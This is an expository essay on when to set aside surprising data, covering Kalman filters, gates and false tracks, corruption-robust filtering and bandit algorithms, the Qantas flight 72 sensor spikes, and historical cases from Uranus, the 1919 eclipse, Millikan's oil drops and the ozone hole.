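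If the air has changed, the controller should expect the next reading to be close to 35.2 °C. If the first reading was a momentary fault, the thermometer must have failed again and happened to give nearly the same value. A change is now about 1,800 times as probable as two separate faults. But a thermometer stuck against a pipe would also have read about 35 °C again, so the odds between a change and a lasting fault are still 2 to 1, and a hundred more readings from the same thermometer would not change them. The other thermometer's reading can tell the two apart, provided nothing could have corrupted both thermometers. If it had read 20.1 °C, the odds would have been more than 5,000 to 1 in favour of a lasting fault.

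### The Kalman filter

The standard tool for tracking a changing quantity is the Kalman filter, which helped guide the Apollo 11 lunar module to its landing. It stores only an estimate and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the greenhouse air normally drifts by about 0.1 °C a minute (one standard deviation), and the thermometer's error is 0.3 °C as before. Every minute, the controller does the following:

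1. It predicts that the temperature will equal the last estimate, and adds 0.01, the variance of a minute's drift, to its uncertainty.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the new reading.
3. It computes the gain, which is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the predicted variance and the thermometer's variance of 0.09.
4. It moves the estimate by the gain times the difference from step 2, and multiplies the variance by one minus the gain.

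After a few readings the gain settles at 0.28. A reading half a degree above the prediction then raises the estimate by 0.14 °C.

If drift and noise both follow normal curves, no other method has a smaller average squared error. But a single false reading of 35.2 °C raises the estimate from 20 to 24.3 °C, and the controller then needs twelve good readings to get back within 0.1 °C. If the air really has jumped to 35.2 °C, the controller needs eleven readings to get within half a degree. The gain is therefore too high for a fault and too low for a real change. The stated uncertainty doesn't help distinguish the two, because it is calculated without using the readings and stays at about 0.16 °C throughout.

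### Gates and false tracks

A common protection is a gate, which makes the controller ignore any reading too far from its prediction. With a gate set at four predicted standard deviations, or 1.4 °C, the false reading of 35.2 °C has no effect, and the controller ignores a correct reading only about once in eleven days.

If the heater jams and the air goes to 35 °C, every correct reading is 15 degrees from the prediction, so the controller rejects them all and continues to report 20 °C. Engineers call this a false track. It persists because the wrong estimate makes the controller reject the readings that would correct it.

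How long this lasts depends on how the program handles a rejected reading. If it treats the reading as missing, the variance of its estimate grows by 0.01 a minute, and the gate slowly widens, taking most of a day to reach 35 °C. If it skips the correction to the estimate but still shrinks the variance in step 4, the gate never reaches 35 °C. The controller can also reject correct readings when the change is gradual. If the air warms by half a degree a minute, the estimate falls further behind, and after about five minutes the readings are outside the gate.

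One repair is to inflate the uncertainty after every rejection. If the controller doubles its predicted standard deviation each time, the gate reaches 35 °C after five rejections, and the sixth reading moves the estimate almost all the way there. A single false reading then only makes the next few estimates slightly noisier. Another repair is to reset the estimate. For example, the controller could restart from the new level after three consecutive rejected readings that agree to within a degree. At the fault rates above, independent momentary faults would trigger this reset only once in several thousand years.

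Both repairs judge whether a change is real by how long it lasts, so they treat a lasting sensor fault as real, just as they would a jammed heater. Both also rely on a guess about how long momentary faults last, and neither would work with a thermometer that fails for ten minutes at a time.

### Waiting for the next reading

Shinohara and colleagues tested an agent that prepares for both a fault and a change in the world. When a reading surprises it, the agent works out how much it would have to loosen both its belief about the world and its trust in the channel to make that reading unsurprising. It doesn't apply this loosening yet. When the next reading arrives, the agent compares an ordinary update with a loosened one and keeps whichever makes the new reading less surprising.

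Shinohara and colleagues compared five agents over 1,000 trials of 100,000 readings. The agents had to track a hidden level between 0 and 100 from readings with a standard deviation of 10. Lasting changes and one-off outliers were equally common, each occurring in 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent of readings. The five agents were the researchers' own, two simplified versions of it, a Kalman filter that adjusts its assumed drift as it goes, and a Bayesian agent that knew the true rates of changes and outliers.

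At the 1 per cent rate, their agent responded identically to changes and outliers when the surprising reading arrived, but differently one reading later. By then, the average loosening (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.58 after a change and 0.09 after an outlier. Even at its fastest setting, the adaptive Kalman filter took four readings to separate the two most clearly. None of the settings tried for that filter or for the simplified agents gave smaller errors than their agent after both changes and outliers.

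The Bayesian agent followed changes better than the other agent but was less stable after outliers, and its overall error was lower at every rate. Its equations suggest why. When a reading is far from its estimate, it gives a change and an outlier equal probability and moves about halfway. This keeps the average squared error low, but the true level is almost certainly not halfway. The agent then compresses its beliefs into one mean and one variance, so it can't carry "still at the old level" and "now at the new one" forward as separate possibilities. Keeping them separate is what made the second reading so informative in the greenhouse. But with three explanations for every reading, ten readings have 59,049 possible histories, so an agent that keeps them separate has to drop or merge most of them.

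Waiting does not always reduce error. When changes and outliers each made up 5 per cent of readings, some settings of the simpler agents had a lower overall error than the agent that waits. The simulations covered only equal rates of changes and outliers, and they included no lasting faults.

### A guarantee for filtering

Gates and resets are rules of thumb, but Chen and colleagues' filter has a proven limit on its error. Even without corrupted readings, noise keeps an agent from recovering the true path exactly, so they measured the error relative to that of a filter that is told which readings to ignore.

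If η is the contamination rate, which must be below one half, T the number of readings, d the number of quantities tracked and m the number measured each time, the average extra loss compared with that filter is at most about

C × η log(1/η) × [m + d × (drift variance ÷ noise variance) × log log T]

where C depends on the system. As corruption becomes rare, the extra loss shrinks to nearly nothing, and it hardly grows with the length of the record. It is larger when the quantity drifts a lot between readings, since a gap in the readings then hides more. The ordinary Kalman filter has no such limit, because a single corrupted reading can cause an error of any size. Chen and colleagues also show that simple outlier removal can do badly, with a total error that grows in proportion to T.

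This formula is for an agent that estimates from the whole record. A somewhat weaker guarantee holds for an agent that has to estimate as the readings come in. Both results assume that the true state moves in normally distributed steps. A heater that raises the air by 15 degrees in a minute, when the usual step is 0.1, breaks that assumption, so the filter isn't guaranteed to follow the jump. The requirement that η be below one half is still a useful check on a gate. If the gate has rejected most of the last hour's readings, the controller can no longer treat the rejected readings as a corrupted minority.

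### Ignoring surprising images

The driving agents of Zollicoffer and colleagues, which ignore surprising observations, face the same problem with camera images instead of temperatures. An agent with several sensors measures surprise by how much their data changes its belief about the current state. It switches off the most surprising sensors one by one, then acts on the combination that produced the least surprise. The agent could still drive with sensors switched off because its training had included randomly missing sensors.

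With one camera, the agent rejects an image if its world model's error in reconstructing that image is five standard deviations above the average for normal driving. It then drives on the model's predictions, which gradually drift from the real road because nothing corrects them. When the agent accepts an image again, it resets its internal record of the situation to match that image.

Unlike the greenhouse gate, the agent judges each image without using its recent history. It checks whether the image looks like normal driving, not whether it matches the current prediction. An agent whose predictions have drifted can therefore still accept a clear image of the real road and avoid the false track. But it may reject a correct image of something that was not in its training.

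Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted images with noise, glare, colour fringes, unstable brightness and blocked regions. In the simulator's four-lane task, rejecting images gave the best scores of the methods they compared. Raising the share of corrupted images generally did more harm than making the corruption stronger, as one would expect if the main danger is driving too long on predictions. They also tried the method on Cosmos, a video-generating model, with 75 per cent of the input frames corrupted. The average quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810, and the final score was close to 0.81 for every type of corruption.

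Two other ways of deciding which images to reject were compared on the driving task. A classifier trained to recognise one kind of noise scored 572 with that noise but −578 under glare. Rejecting images by how surprising they were scored 242 with the noise and 100 under glare. The scores varied widely between runs, but they illustrate the risk of training a detector only on the faults its designers thought of.

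Zollicoffer and colleagues altered the world itself only in a side experiment with a computer game, for example by making harmless-looking cows attack. Ignoring the most surprising views seemed to help there too, though they say only that this shows some potential. A harder case is a car whose camera correctly shows a child running into the road while its other sensors show nothing, because the surprising sensor is the one that is right.

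### Acting before the answer is in

The greenhouse controller must choose whether to open the vents while it waits. As before, leaving them shut loses 100 units if the heater has jammed, and opening them loses 20 if it hasn't. After the first reading of 35.2 °C, the probability of a jam is about 15 per cent. The expected loss is therefore 15.4 units with the vents shut and 16.9 with them open. Another measurement is most useful when the expected losses are nearly equal, as they are here.

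If the controller waits a minute and reads the same thermometer again, the reading will probably be about 20 °C, and the controller can safely leave the vents shut. If the reading is 35 °C again, the controller should open them, although there is a one-in-three chance that the cause is a lasting thermometer fault. The extra reading reduces the expected loss by nearly 14 units, to 1.5. If the heater has jammed, the crop overheats during the wait, but this would outweigh the benefit only if one minute caused more than 90 of the 100 units of damage.

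After a second high reading, the expected loss with the vents open is 6.7 units, so the keeper should be willing to accept up to that much loss to get a reading from an independent thermometer. The controller can open the vents at once, while she fetches the thermometer, and close them if it reads 20 °C, with only a few minutes' chill.

The problem is worse for an agent whose choices determine what it observes. Lykouris and colleagues study such an agent, facing an adversary with a corruption budget of C. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, option A gives 0.6 on average and option B gives 0.5, and the agent will choose T = 1,000,000 times. It alternates between the two and puts error bars of ±√(ln T ÷ n) around each option's average, where n is the number of times it has tried that option. When the bars no longer overlap, it permanently drops the option with the lower average. If the adversary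 makes A give 0 and B give 1 for the first 112 rounds, the agent drops A. It then loses an average of 0.1 in every later round, or almost 100,000 in all, from a corruption of at most 112. This is another false track, and the agent can't discover it because it no longer tries A.

If the agent knows C, it can protect itself by widening its error bars. Corruption totalling C can shift the average of n payoffs by at most C/n, so the agent adds C/n to each bar. With C = 112, the attack fails. If no one attacks, the agent needs about 9,500 tries of each option instead of 5,500 before it can drop B, and its loss rises from about 550 to about 950. That increase is reasonable for protection against a loss of 100,000.

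An agent that doesn't know C can run several versions of the procedure at once, some fast and some slow, and pick at random which of them to use in each round. A version it uses in only one round in a hundred receives on average one hundredth of the corruption, so it is slow but hard to fool. When a slow version drops an option, the faster ones must drop it too. Lykouris and colleagues prove that the regret, the payoff the agent loses by not always choosing the best option, is then at most of the order of

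sum over the worse options of [(K × C + log T) ÷ Δ] × log(KT)

where K is the number of options and Δ is how much less an option pays than the best one. The regret grows in proportion to C, and they show that this can't be avoided by any algorithm that does as well as possible on clean payoffs. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) gives another method that doesn't need to know C, and reports that it tolerates a significant amount of corruption with almost no loss of performance.

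If a fixed share of payoffs is corrupt, C grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and this bound no longer guarantees that the loss per round shrinks.

Under these guarantees, a real change also counts as corruption, because the model assumes that every option has a fixed distribution of payoffs. Treating the building work next to the restaurant as corruption is sensible if the work ends in a month. But if option A permanently became worse by 0.2 after half a million rounds, the change would use up a budget of 100,000, and the guarantee would be worthless.

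### The spikes on Qantas flight 72

A greenhouse controller can usually wait for a second reading, but a flight computer has much less time because an aircraft can stall if its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The designers of the Airbus A330 therefore had to limit how long its computers could ignore the sensors, and that limit contributed to the accident on Qantas flight 72 in 2008.

According to the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, three units reported the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the airflow. The computers used the median of the three units for most quantities, but not for angle of attack, because two of the sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slipped sideways, those two could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong even if the left sensor was correct. On a test flight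 of the related A340 in December 1991, both right-hand values were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct unit.

Airbus redesigned the rule. In the final version, the computers used the average of unit 1 on the left and unit 2 on the right, and compared all three units 25 times a second:

- If any unit stayed too far from the median for more than one second, the computers ignored it for the rest of the flight.
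- If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far even briefly, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took the current average of units 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with unit 3 and without the usual limit on how fast the value could change.

Airbus had a reason for letting the computers use an unchecked value. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could use an old value while manoeuvring, so it designed the rule to make the computers take a fresh value before beginning another 1.2-second hold. In the terms used for the greenhouse, the hold was a gate and the fresh value was its reset rule.

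The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when unit 1 began sending false spikes. Two minutes later, two spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus reconstructed the values in a simulation that matched the recorded movements of the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down.

| Time from the first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
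| 0 to 1.2 seconds | a spike lasting less than a second | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | normal again | 2.3° | falling gradually from 26° |

The computers calculated from the 26° value that the aircraft was about to stall. Two protections then pitched the nose down, together moving the elevators by 10°. When the spike ended, the limit on how fast the value could change, which normally kept false jumps out, slowed its return to the correct value. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft dropped 650 feet and pitched down again less than three minutes later.

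The rule could handle a unit that failed for longer than a second, and most repeated spikes. Unit 1 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006, producing half an hour of false stall warnings with no reported effect on the flight path. A spike shorter than a second could get through only if another followed at the moment the hold ended.

In its safety assessment, Airbus had found only one way for false data to cause such a dive, the failure of two units at once, and had calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight, and the supplier's list of possible failures did not include a unit that produced them repeatedly.

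The computers also misidentified the faulty part. Each had two halves that checked each other's calculations, but the halves sampled the sensors at slightly different times, so when the false value arrived, they briefly calculated different elevator positions. The system treated this as a computer fault and handed control of the elevators to another computer, which received the same false data. Unit 1 stayed in use. It had been sending spikes for two minutes before the first dive, but the rule kept no count of them, so it treated each new spike like the first.

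ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the repair. Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that each unit's values are consistent over time. If a unit's values oscillate, the computers now reject that unit for the rest of the flight. They can then detect a disagreement between the two remaining units but can't identify which one is wrong. Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled other data from these units and found further weaknesses against repeated spikes. None was significant, and all arose when one of the three units was already out of use.

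## Four decisions to set data aside in the history of science

The A330's computers had about a second to judge each spike, and nobody could reverse their decision. Scientists who doubt an observation usually have months or years to decide what to do with it. If they keep a record, others can check the decision later with better instruments or a better theory, as happened in each of the four cases below.

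### The early sightings of Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but several astronomers before him had recorded it as a star. Their sightings mattered because the planet takes 84 years to go round the Sun. By 1821, when the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables of its future positions, regular observations covered less than half an orbit, while the old sightings went back to 1690.

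According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Bouvard, Alexis* (2008), astronomers already knew of eleven sightings of Uranus from before its discovery in 1781, and Bouvard found nine more in fifteen volumes of Pierre Lemonnier's records. He then set up 77 equations that allowed for the pull of the known planets, but no orbit fitted both the old sightings and the observations made since 1781. He calculated his tables from the later observations alone.

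Bouvard had some grounds for suspicion, because Lemonnier's records were disordered and badly written, and many of the times in them were inaccurate. The sky appears to turn 15 seconds of arc each second (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a clock error of four seconds could put the planet a minute of arc out of place. But Bouvard also dropped sightings by other astronomers, which could be wrong only if those astronomers had made errors of their own.

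In the introduction to his tables, Bouvard acknowledged the conflict and left for the future the question of whether the old observations were wrong or some unnoticed outside influence had acted on Uranus. Within a few years the planet was falling behind his predictions, and he became convinced, earlier than most astronomers, that an unknown body was responsible. He died in 1843, three years before astronomers found Neptune.

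Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations led to the discovery of Neptune, had corrected the old sightings for the bending of light in the atmosphere and for the apparent shift caused by the Earth's motion. He found them much more accurate than astronomers had supposed. *The Historical Observations* (Whitmore, 2026) lists some of the gaps that remained between the observed positions and those calculated without Neptune.

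| Year | Observer | Observed minus calculated position, in seconds of arc |
|---|---|---|
| 1690 | Flamsteed | +67.1 |
| 1715 | Flamsteed | +110.0 |
| 1756 | Mayer | −4.9 |
| 1769 | Lemonnier (six observations) | −55.0 |

The largest gap is about one seventeenth of the Moon's apparent width. The gaps are large and positive early on and negative later, and the last figure rests on six observations. Careless timing would have scattered the errors in both directions throughout. The pattern is therefore hard to explain by separate mistakes, but a slow pull from another planet would produce it.

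The observations after 1781 had fitted an orbit well because adjusting an orbit's size, shape, orientation and other quantities can compensate for much of a small disturbance over half a circuit. Neptune sped Uranus up for several years before 1821 and slowed it down afterwards. Bouvard's orbit included some of the extra speed, so his predictions ran ahead of the planet once Neptune began to slow it. By 1845, according to Whitmore, even the best orbit calculated without Neptune missed the observed positions by over 120 seconds of arc.

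Whitmore thinks the modern observations could still have seemed to fit an ordinary orbit, and that only their conflict with the old ones proved that there had to be another planet. This seems too strong, given the size of that last discrepancy. But the old sightings more than doubled the period over which Le Verrier could trace the disturbance, and once astronomers knew about Neptune, they could fit the old and new observations together.

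Bouvard's decision was reasonable for producing tables, since including data he couldn't fit would have immediately made the predictions worse. He had much weaker grounds for judging that the old sightings were wrong. His decision also did less harm than one might expect. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography credits the failure of his tables with prompting the search for Neptune and probably bringing the discovery forward by several decades.

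### The eclipse plates of 1919

Einstein's general relativity predicts that starlight passing the edge of the Sun will bend by 1.75 seconds of arc. If light fell towards the Sun as ordinary matter does under Newton's law, it would bend by half as much, 0.87 seconds, and if gravity did not affect light, it would not bend at all. Before radio telescopes, astronomers could test this only during a total eclipse, when stars close to the Sun become visible. They photographed the stars on glass plates and compared these with plates of the same stars taken at night.

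Two British expeditions observed the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson of the Greenwich observatory went to Sobral in Brazil with an astrographic telescope, a wide-field instrument made for mapping stars, and a second telescope with a smaller 4-inch lens. Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took another astrographic lens to the island of Principe, off West Africa, where cloud hid most of the stars. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920) reported the results in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*. The table gives these results in seconds of arc, with standard deviations, alongside a remeasurement published in 1979.

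| Instrument | Plates used | Stars per plate | Result in 1920 | Remeasured, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Principe, astrographic | 2 | 5 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 6 to 12 | 0.93 or 1.52 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The Greenwich team, led by the Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, gave the Sobral astrographic plates almost no weight. The main result from those plates, 0.93 arcseconds, was close to the Newtonian prediction.

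The observers had distrusted these plates before anyone measured them. At three in the morning after the eclipse, they developed four and found that the telescope had gone badly out of focus. A note made at the time ends, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." They attributed the change to the Sun heating the mirror that directed light into the telescope. By July the telescope was back in focus, although nobody had adjusted anything.

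The blurring mattered because a change of focus can also slightly magnify the picture, which moves the stars outwards as gravity does. Magnification moves the outermost stars most, whereas gravity moves those nearest the Sun most, so good measurements of enough stars can separate the two effects. The team measured the blurred plates in only one direction, north to south, and could not separate the effects well. For the five brightest stars, the deflection at the Sun's edge and the effect of magnification added up to about 1.7 seconds of arc. The magnification estimated from the plates accounted for nearly 0.8 of this, leaving a deflection of 0.93. If the telescope had not changed between May and July, only known effects of the atmosphere and the Earth's motion would have altered the scale. Those accounted for about 0.2, which would leave a deflection of 1.52.

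The plates therefore agreed with Newton only if the telescope's magnification had changed a good deal during the eclipse. Crispino and Kennefick (2019) make this point in Dyson's defence in *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity*. Anyone who wanted to use the plates against Einstein had to assume a malfunction large enough to make them untrustworthy.

#### The charge against Eddington

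In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour suggested that Eddington's bias had shaped the selection of data. He already believed in the theory, and as a pacifist he hoped that a British confirmation of a German's work would help reconcile the two countries' scientists. Later writers dropped Earman and Glymour's qualifications, and by the 2000s readers of popular books were repeating that Eddington had faked his results.

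In *Not Only Because of Theory*, Kennefick (2007) examined the surviving letters and worksheets and found that Eddington was the wrong man to accuse. The Greenwich team analysed the Sobral plates without Eddington, who was in Cambridge. On 3 October 1919, Eddington wrote to Dyson that he was glad to hear the 4-inch plates gave the full deflection, because he had been worrying about how to reconcile his own plates with the half deflection. The decision to reject the astrographic plates is written on the data sheets in what seems to be Dyson's handwriting. Dyson was sceptical of relativity, and told a colleague in 1920 that the result was contrary to what he had expected.

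Eddington even resisted a step that would have helped Einstein. In his first draft, Dyson averaged the results from the two Sobral instruments to get 1.83, and remarked how close this came to the theory. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to combine a result that disagreed with one that agreed "and so obtain still better agreement". The published report omitted the average.

Kennefick's case is strong for the Sobral plates but weaker for those from Principe. Eddington analysed the Principe plates himself and kept a result based on two cloudy photographs. Kennefick accepts that another experimenter might have thrown them away. Eddington argued for keeping them because he had measured the telescope's scale separately, using plates of another part of the sky. With the scale known, the Newtonian and Einsteinian predictions differed by about 0.6 seconds of arc on his plates, instead of 0.3.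 He added that the temperature on Principe hardly varied, so the scale was unlikely to have changed. In 1923 the American astronomer W. W. Campbell wrote that the logic of giving weight to Principe and almost none to the Sobral astrographic plates "does not seem entirely clear", since the Sobral images were better.

#### Did leaving the plates out matter?

Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, calculated a weighted average of 1.93 ± 0.17 without the disputed plates and 1.90 ± 0.16 with them. Earman and Glymour had guessed that including data from all three instruments would put the average between the two predictions. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found that it stays above Einstein's value, even with the smaller uncertainty of 0.48 that Earman and Glymour had given the disputed plates.

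These averages depend on how far one trusts the blurred plates. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody give the plates an uncertainty of 0.9, the scatter of the individual plates in their own fit, as a rough allowance for an unknown fault. If the errors in the 18 measurements from these plates had been independent, the measurements' scatter of 0.47 would give their average an uncertainty of 0.47 ÷ √18, or 0.11, and the combined result of all three instruments would fall to about 1.2, between Newton's and Einstein's predictions. But the same warm mirror had affected every plate, so averaging could not remove its error. The decision to set the plates aside was therefore a judgement that their errors were shared, and the note made the night after the eclipse supports that judgement.

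The 4-inch telescope provided an independent check because it had its own lens and mirror, whereas OPERA's second neutrino run used the same timing chain as the first. Dyson still wanted the measurement repeated, and observations of the 1922 eclipse in Australia supported Einstein's value.

In 1978 staff at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the Sobral plates with a modern machine, this time in both directions. The astrographic plates gave 1.55 ± 0.34, very close to the 1.52 that Dyson's team had printed as an alternative. The plates had contained usable information that the 1919 analysis could not extract reliably. Stephen Hawking nevertheless wrote in 1988 that a later examination had shown errors as large as the effect itself. Two astronomers wrote to a journal to correct him, and they could cite the new measurements because the observatory had kept the plates.

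### Millikan's oil drops

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by timing tiny drops of oil as they moved between two metal plates. He timed a drop as it fell under its own weight, then switched on a voltage and timed it as it rose. The speed of the fall gave the drop's size, and the two speeds together gave its charge. Each charge came out as a whole-number multiple of one unit, the charge of the electron, e. His opponent Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, reported charges smaller than e, known as subelectrons.

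Millikan's August 1913 paper gave results for 58 drops. He wrote that "this is not a selected group of drops" and that it represented every drop he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. He recorded 175 drops in his notebooks, according to the SHiPS Resource Center's *Flirting with Fraud*.

The historian Gerald Holton brought Millikan's notebooks to wide attention in 1978. Beside the measurements, he found comments in which Millikan praised some runs and rejected others. Holton was interested in how a scientist's assumptions guide the treatment of data. Millikan was confident that charge came in equal units, so when a drop seemed to disagree, he took it as a sign of a faulty measurement. Later books on scientific fraud used the same notebooks to present him as a cheat.

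Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, recalculated the results from Millikan's notebooks. He found that including the omitted drops would hardly have changed the value of e, and that leaving them out mainly made the measurement look somewhat more precise. He was still uneasy about the "disquieting notion" that Millikan had analysed his data selectively to support what he already believed. According to Wilcox, Franklin also thought that Millikan had regarded the existence of a unit of charge as settled by his 1911 report. If so, Millikan may have seen the later work mainly as a way to get a better value for e, which would make dropping poor measurements seem harmless to him.

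Goodstein (2000), in *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan*, argued that the famous sentence refers only to drops for which Millikan had completed a full series of observations. The notebooks cover a longer period than the 60 days, and Goodstein counted only about 100 drops within those days. Millikan abandoned about 25 of these partway through and published 58 of the remaining 75 or so. There were physical reasons to exclude many of the others, since air molecules jostle very small drops too much and very large ones fall too fast to time accurately.

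Goodstein's reading explains most of the missing drops, and 58 out of 75 is much less alarming than 58 out of 175. But it doesn't make Millikan's sentence true as written, since he referred to all the drops "experimented on". It also doesn't explain every omission. According to *Allan Franklin, Selectivity and Discord* (2022), a review of one of Franklin's books, a drop that Millikan left out on 16 April 1912 was among his most consistent measurements, and he had at first marked it for publication.

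Millikan often calculated a drop's charge before deciding whether to use it, so the result could have influenced his decision. Even if he had a good physical reason for each exclusion, readers of the 1913 paper could not have checked those reasons, because he did not say that he had excluded anything.

#### The error that affected every drop

Millikan's value for the electron's charge was too low, but his selection of data had little to do with the error. APS's *August, 1913* gives his value as 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, compared with today's 1.602. The difference is 0.6 per cent, about three times the uncertainty he claimed. The article says he had probably used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air, which measures how strongly air resists the drop's motion.

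A viscosity error has a magnified effect because it enters the calculation twice. At a given falling speed, the calculated radius of a drop is proportional to the square root of the viscosity. The drag on it is proportional to the viscosity times the radius. The calculated charge is therefore proportional to

viscosity × √viscosity = viscosity^(3/2)

An error of 0.4 per cent in the viscosity is enough to produce the 0.6 per cent error in e. It would have shifted the results from all 175 drops in the same direction, so no rule for rejecting outliers could have detected it.

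#### Did later values creep upwards?

In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that later experimenters got values slightly above Millikan's, then slightly above those, until they reached the right one. By his account, they looked for a mistake when a result came out too high, and looked less hard when it came out close to Millikan's. Many people have repeated the story as an example of how an accepted value can bias the search for errors.

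Feynman gave no list of measurements, and the values that physicists adopted don't fit a gradual climb very well. Raymond Birge's widely used survey of physical constants put e slightly below Millikan's value in 1929 and about 0.6 per cent above it in 1941. Between those dates, experiments with X-rays and crystals produced higher values, and new measurements showed that Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air was too low. That looks more like a late correction. Some experimenters may still have behaved as Feynman described, since the adopted values may not show what each of them did. But anyone who repeated the oil-drop experiment with Millikan's viscosity figure would have got a low answer even without bias.

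### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply each spring. NASA satellites had been measuring ozone over Antarctica for years. According to a story repeated in many textbooks, NASA's software had discarded the low values as errors, and nobody noticed until the scientists rechecked their data after the British paper appeared.

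The software did flag ozone values below 180 Dobson units as suspect, according to *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017). One Dobson unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Two of the NASA scientists involved, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the satellite measured reflected ultraviolet light, and the program used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height to convert this into an amount of ozone. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units. The conversion was unreliable far outside that range, so the flag marked the limit of the program's model. The scientists could still retrieve the flagged values.

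The team also noticed the flags. Slow computers had left processing about nine months behind, so nobody at NASA could see the data for October 1983 until mid-1984. Bhartia and McPeters date the processing to June, and Gavin dates it to August. They say that the data managers found the anomaly within hours and that the team analysed it within days. At first the scientists suspected the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life and already had damaged optics, but they soon ruled out a malfunction. The readings for the rest of the world were normal.

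The team next compared the satellite's readings with those from an instrument on the ground. The only Antarctic data readily available came from a station at the South Pole that the team had long relied on. Its readings were about 300 units, a normal value and roughly twice the satellite's. These readings were wrong because the station's operators had read the wrong channels on the instrument, and they later retracted the figures.

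The comparison was the right kind of check, since nothing that could go wrong with the satellite would affect an instrument at the South Pole, but its result was very misleading. Suppose the team had thought real ozone loss and a satellite error equally likely, and had expected the station to report a normal value by mistake only one time in 50. The station's normal reading would then have reduced the probability of real loss from 50 per cent to about 2. These numbers are invented, but any team that trusted the station would have become much less confident in the satellite.

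In October 1984 the team obtained new data directly from the South Pole, which agreed with the satellite data. In December it submitted a summary of its findings to a conference to be held the following August. Farman's paper appeared between the submission and the conference.

Farman remembered NASA's part differently. In an interview quoted by a reader of Gavin's article, he said the program had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data but "no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters have an obvious interest in saying otherwise. But the conference summary supports them, because they submitted it five months before the British paper came out.

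There had been earlier chances to find the loss. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting where the program had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. Most of the failures caused by very low values were over the Antarctic. When he showed the plots to the team in 1978, the senior scientists discussed them for most of an hour and reached no conclusion. He considers this an early sign of ozone destruction, and it may have been, although the team couldn't then tell whether such readings came from the atmosphere or from the method. Because the failures were concentrated in one region, the team at least had a reason to request measurements from the ground.

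In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, also wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm values of about 200 units at Halley Bay. His letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data, and there is no record that anyone forwarded it to the team that did. The British had not sent the Halley Bay measurements to the international archive, so the satellite team could not look them up either, and neither group knew that the other's data supported its own.

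### Comparing the decisions

| Case | Was there a reason for doubt apart from the result? | Did the scientists keep and report the data? | Was there an independent check? | Was the decision right on the evidence then available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | Partly: many of Lemonnier's times were inaccurate | Yes, and Bouvard admitted the conflict | Not until Uranus departed from the tables | Yes for making tables, no as a verdict on the old sightings |
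| 1919 eclipse | Yes: the images were visibly blurred before anyone measured them | Yes, with both possible values | Yes, from the 4-inch telescope and, less precisely, Principe | Yes |
| Oil drops | Often, but Millikan could see the results when he chose | He kept them but denied any selection | Other methods, years later | Defensible for many drops, but the statement to readers was wrong |
| Ozone | Yes: an ageing satellite and values outside the program's range | Yes, with flags, though publication came late | Yes, but the station's first report was false | Yes to wait for confirmation, though the team could have sought more ground data sooner |

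These answers involve some judgement, especially in the last column, because we now know that Neptune exists and that relativity passed its later tests. Dyson's decision would have been just as reasonable if measurements from the 1922 eclipse had contradicted Einstein's prediction.

The table also doesn't show how often scientists are wrong to set data aside. In three of the four cases, the suspect data turned out to contain good information, which is largely why people still tell the stories. Suppose a laboratory rejects 1,000 readings, of which 995 are faults and five are real discoveries. If historians write about any of these readings, they will write about the five discoveries. Famous cases can therefore make keeping strange readings look more valuable than it is. They can also make it look less valuable, because historians can't find a true reading that a scientist rejected and never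 wrote down.
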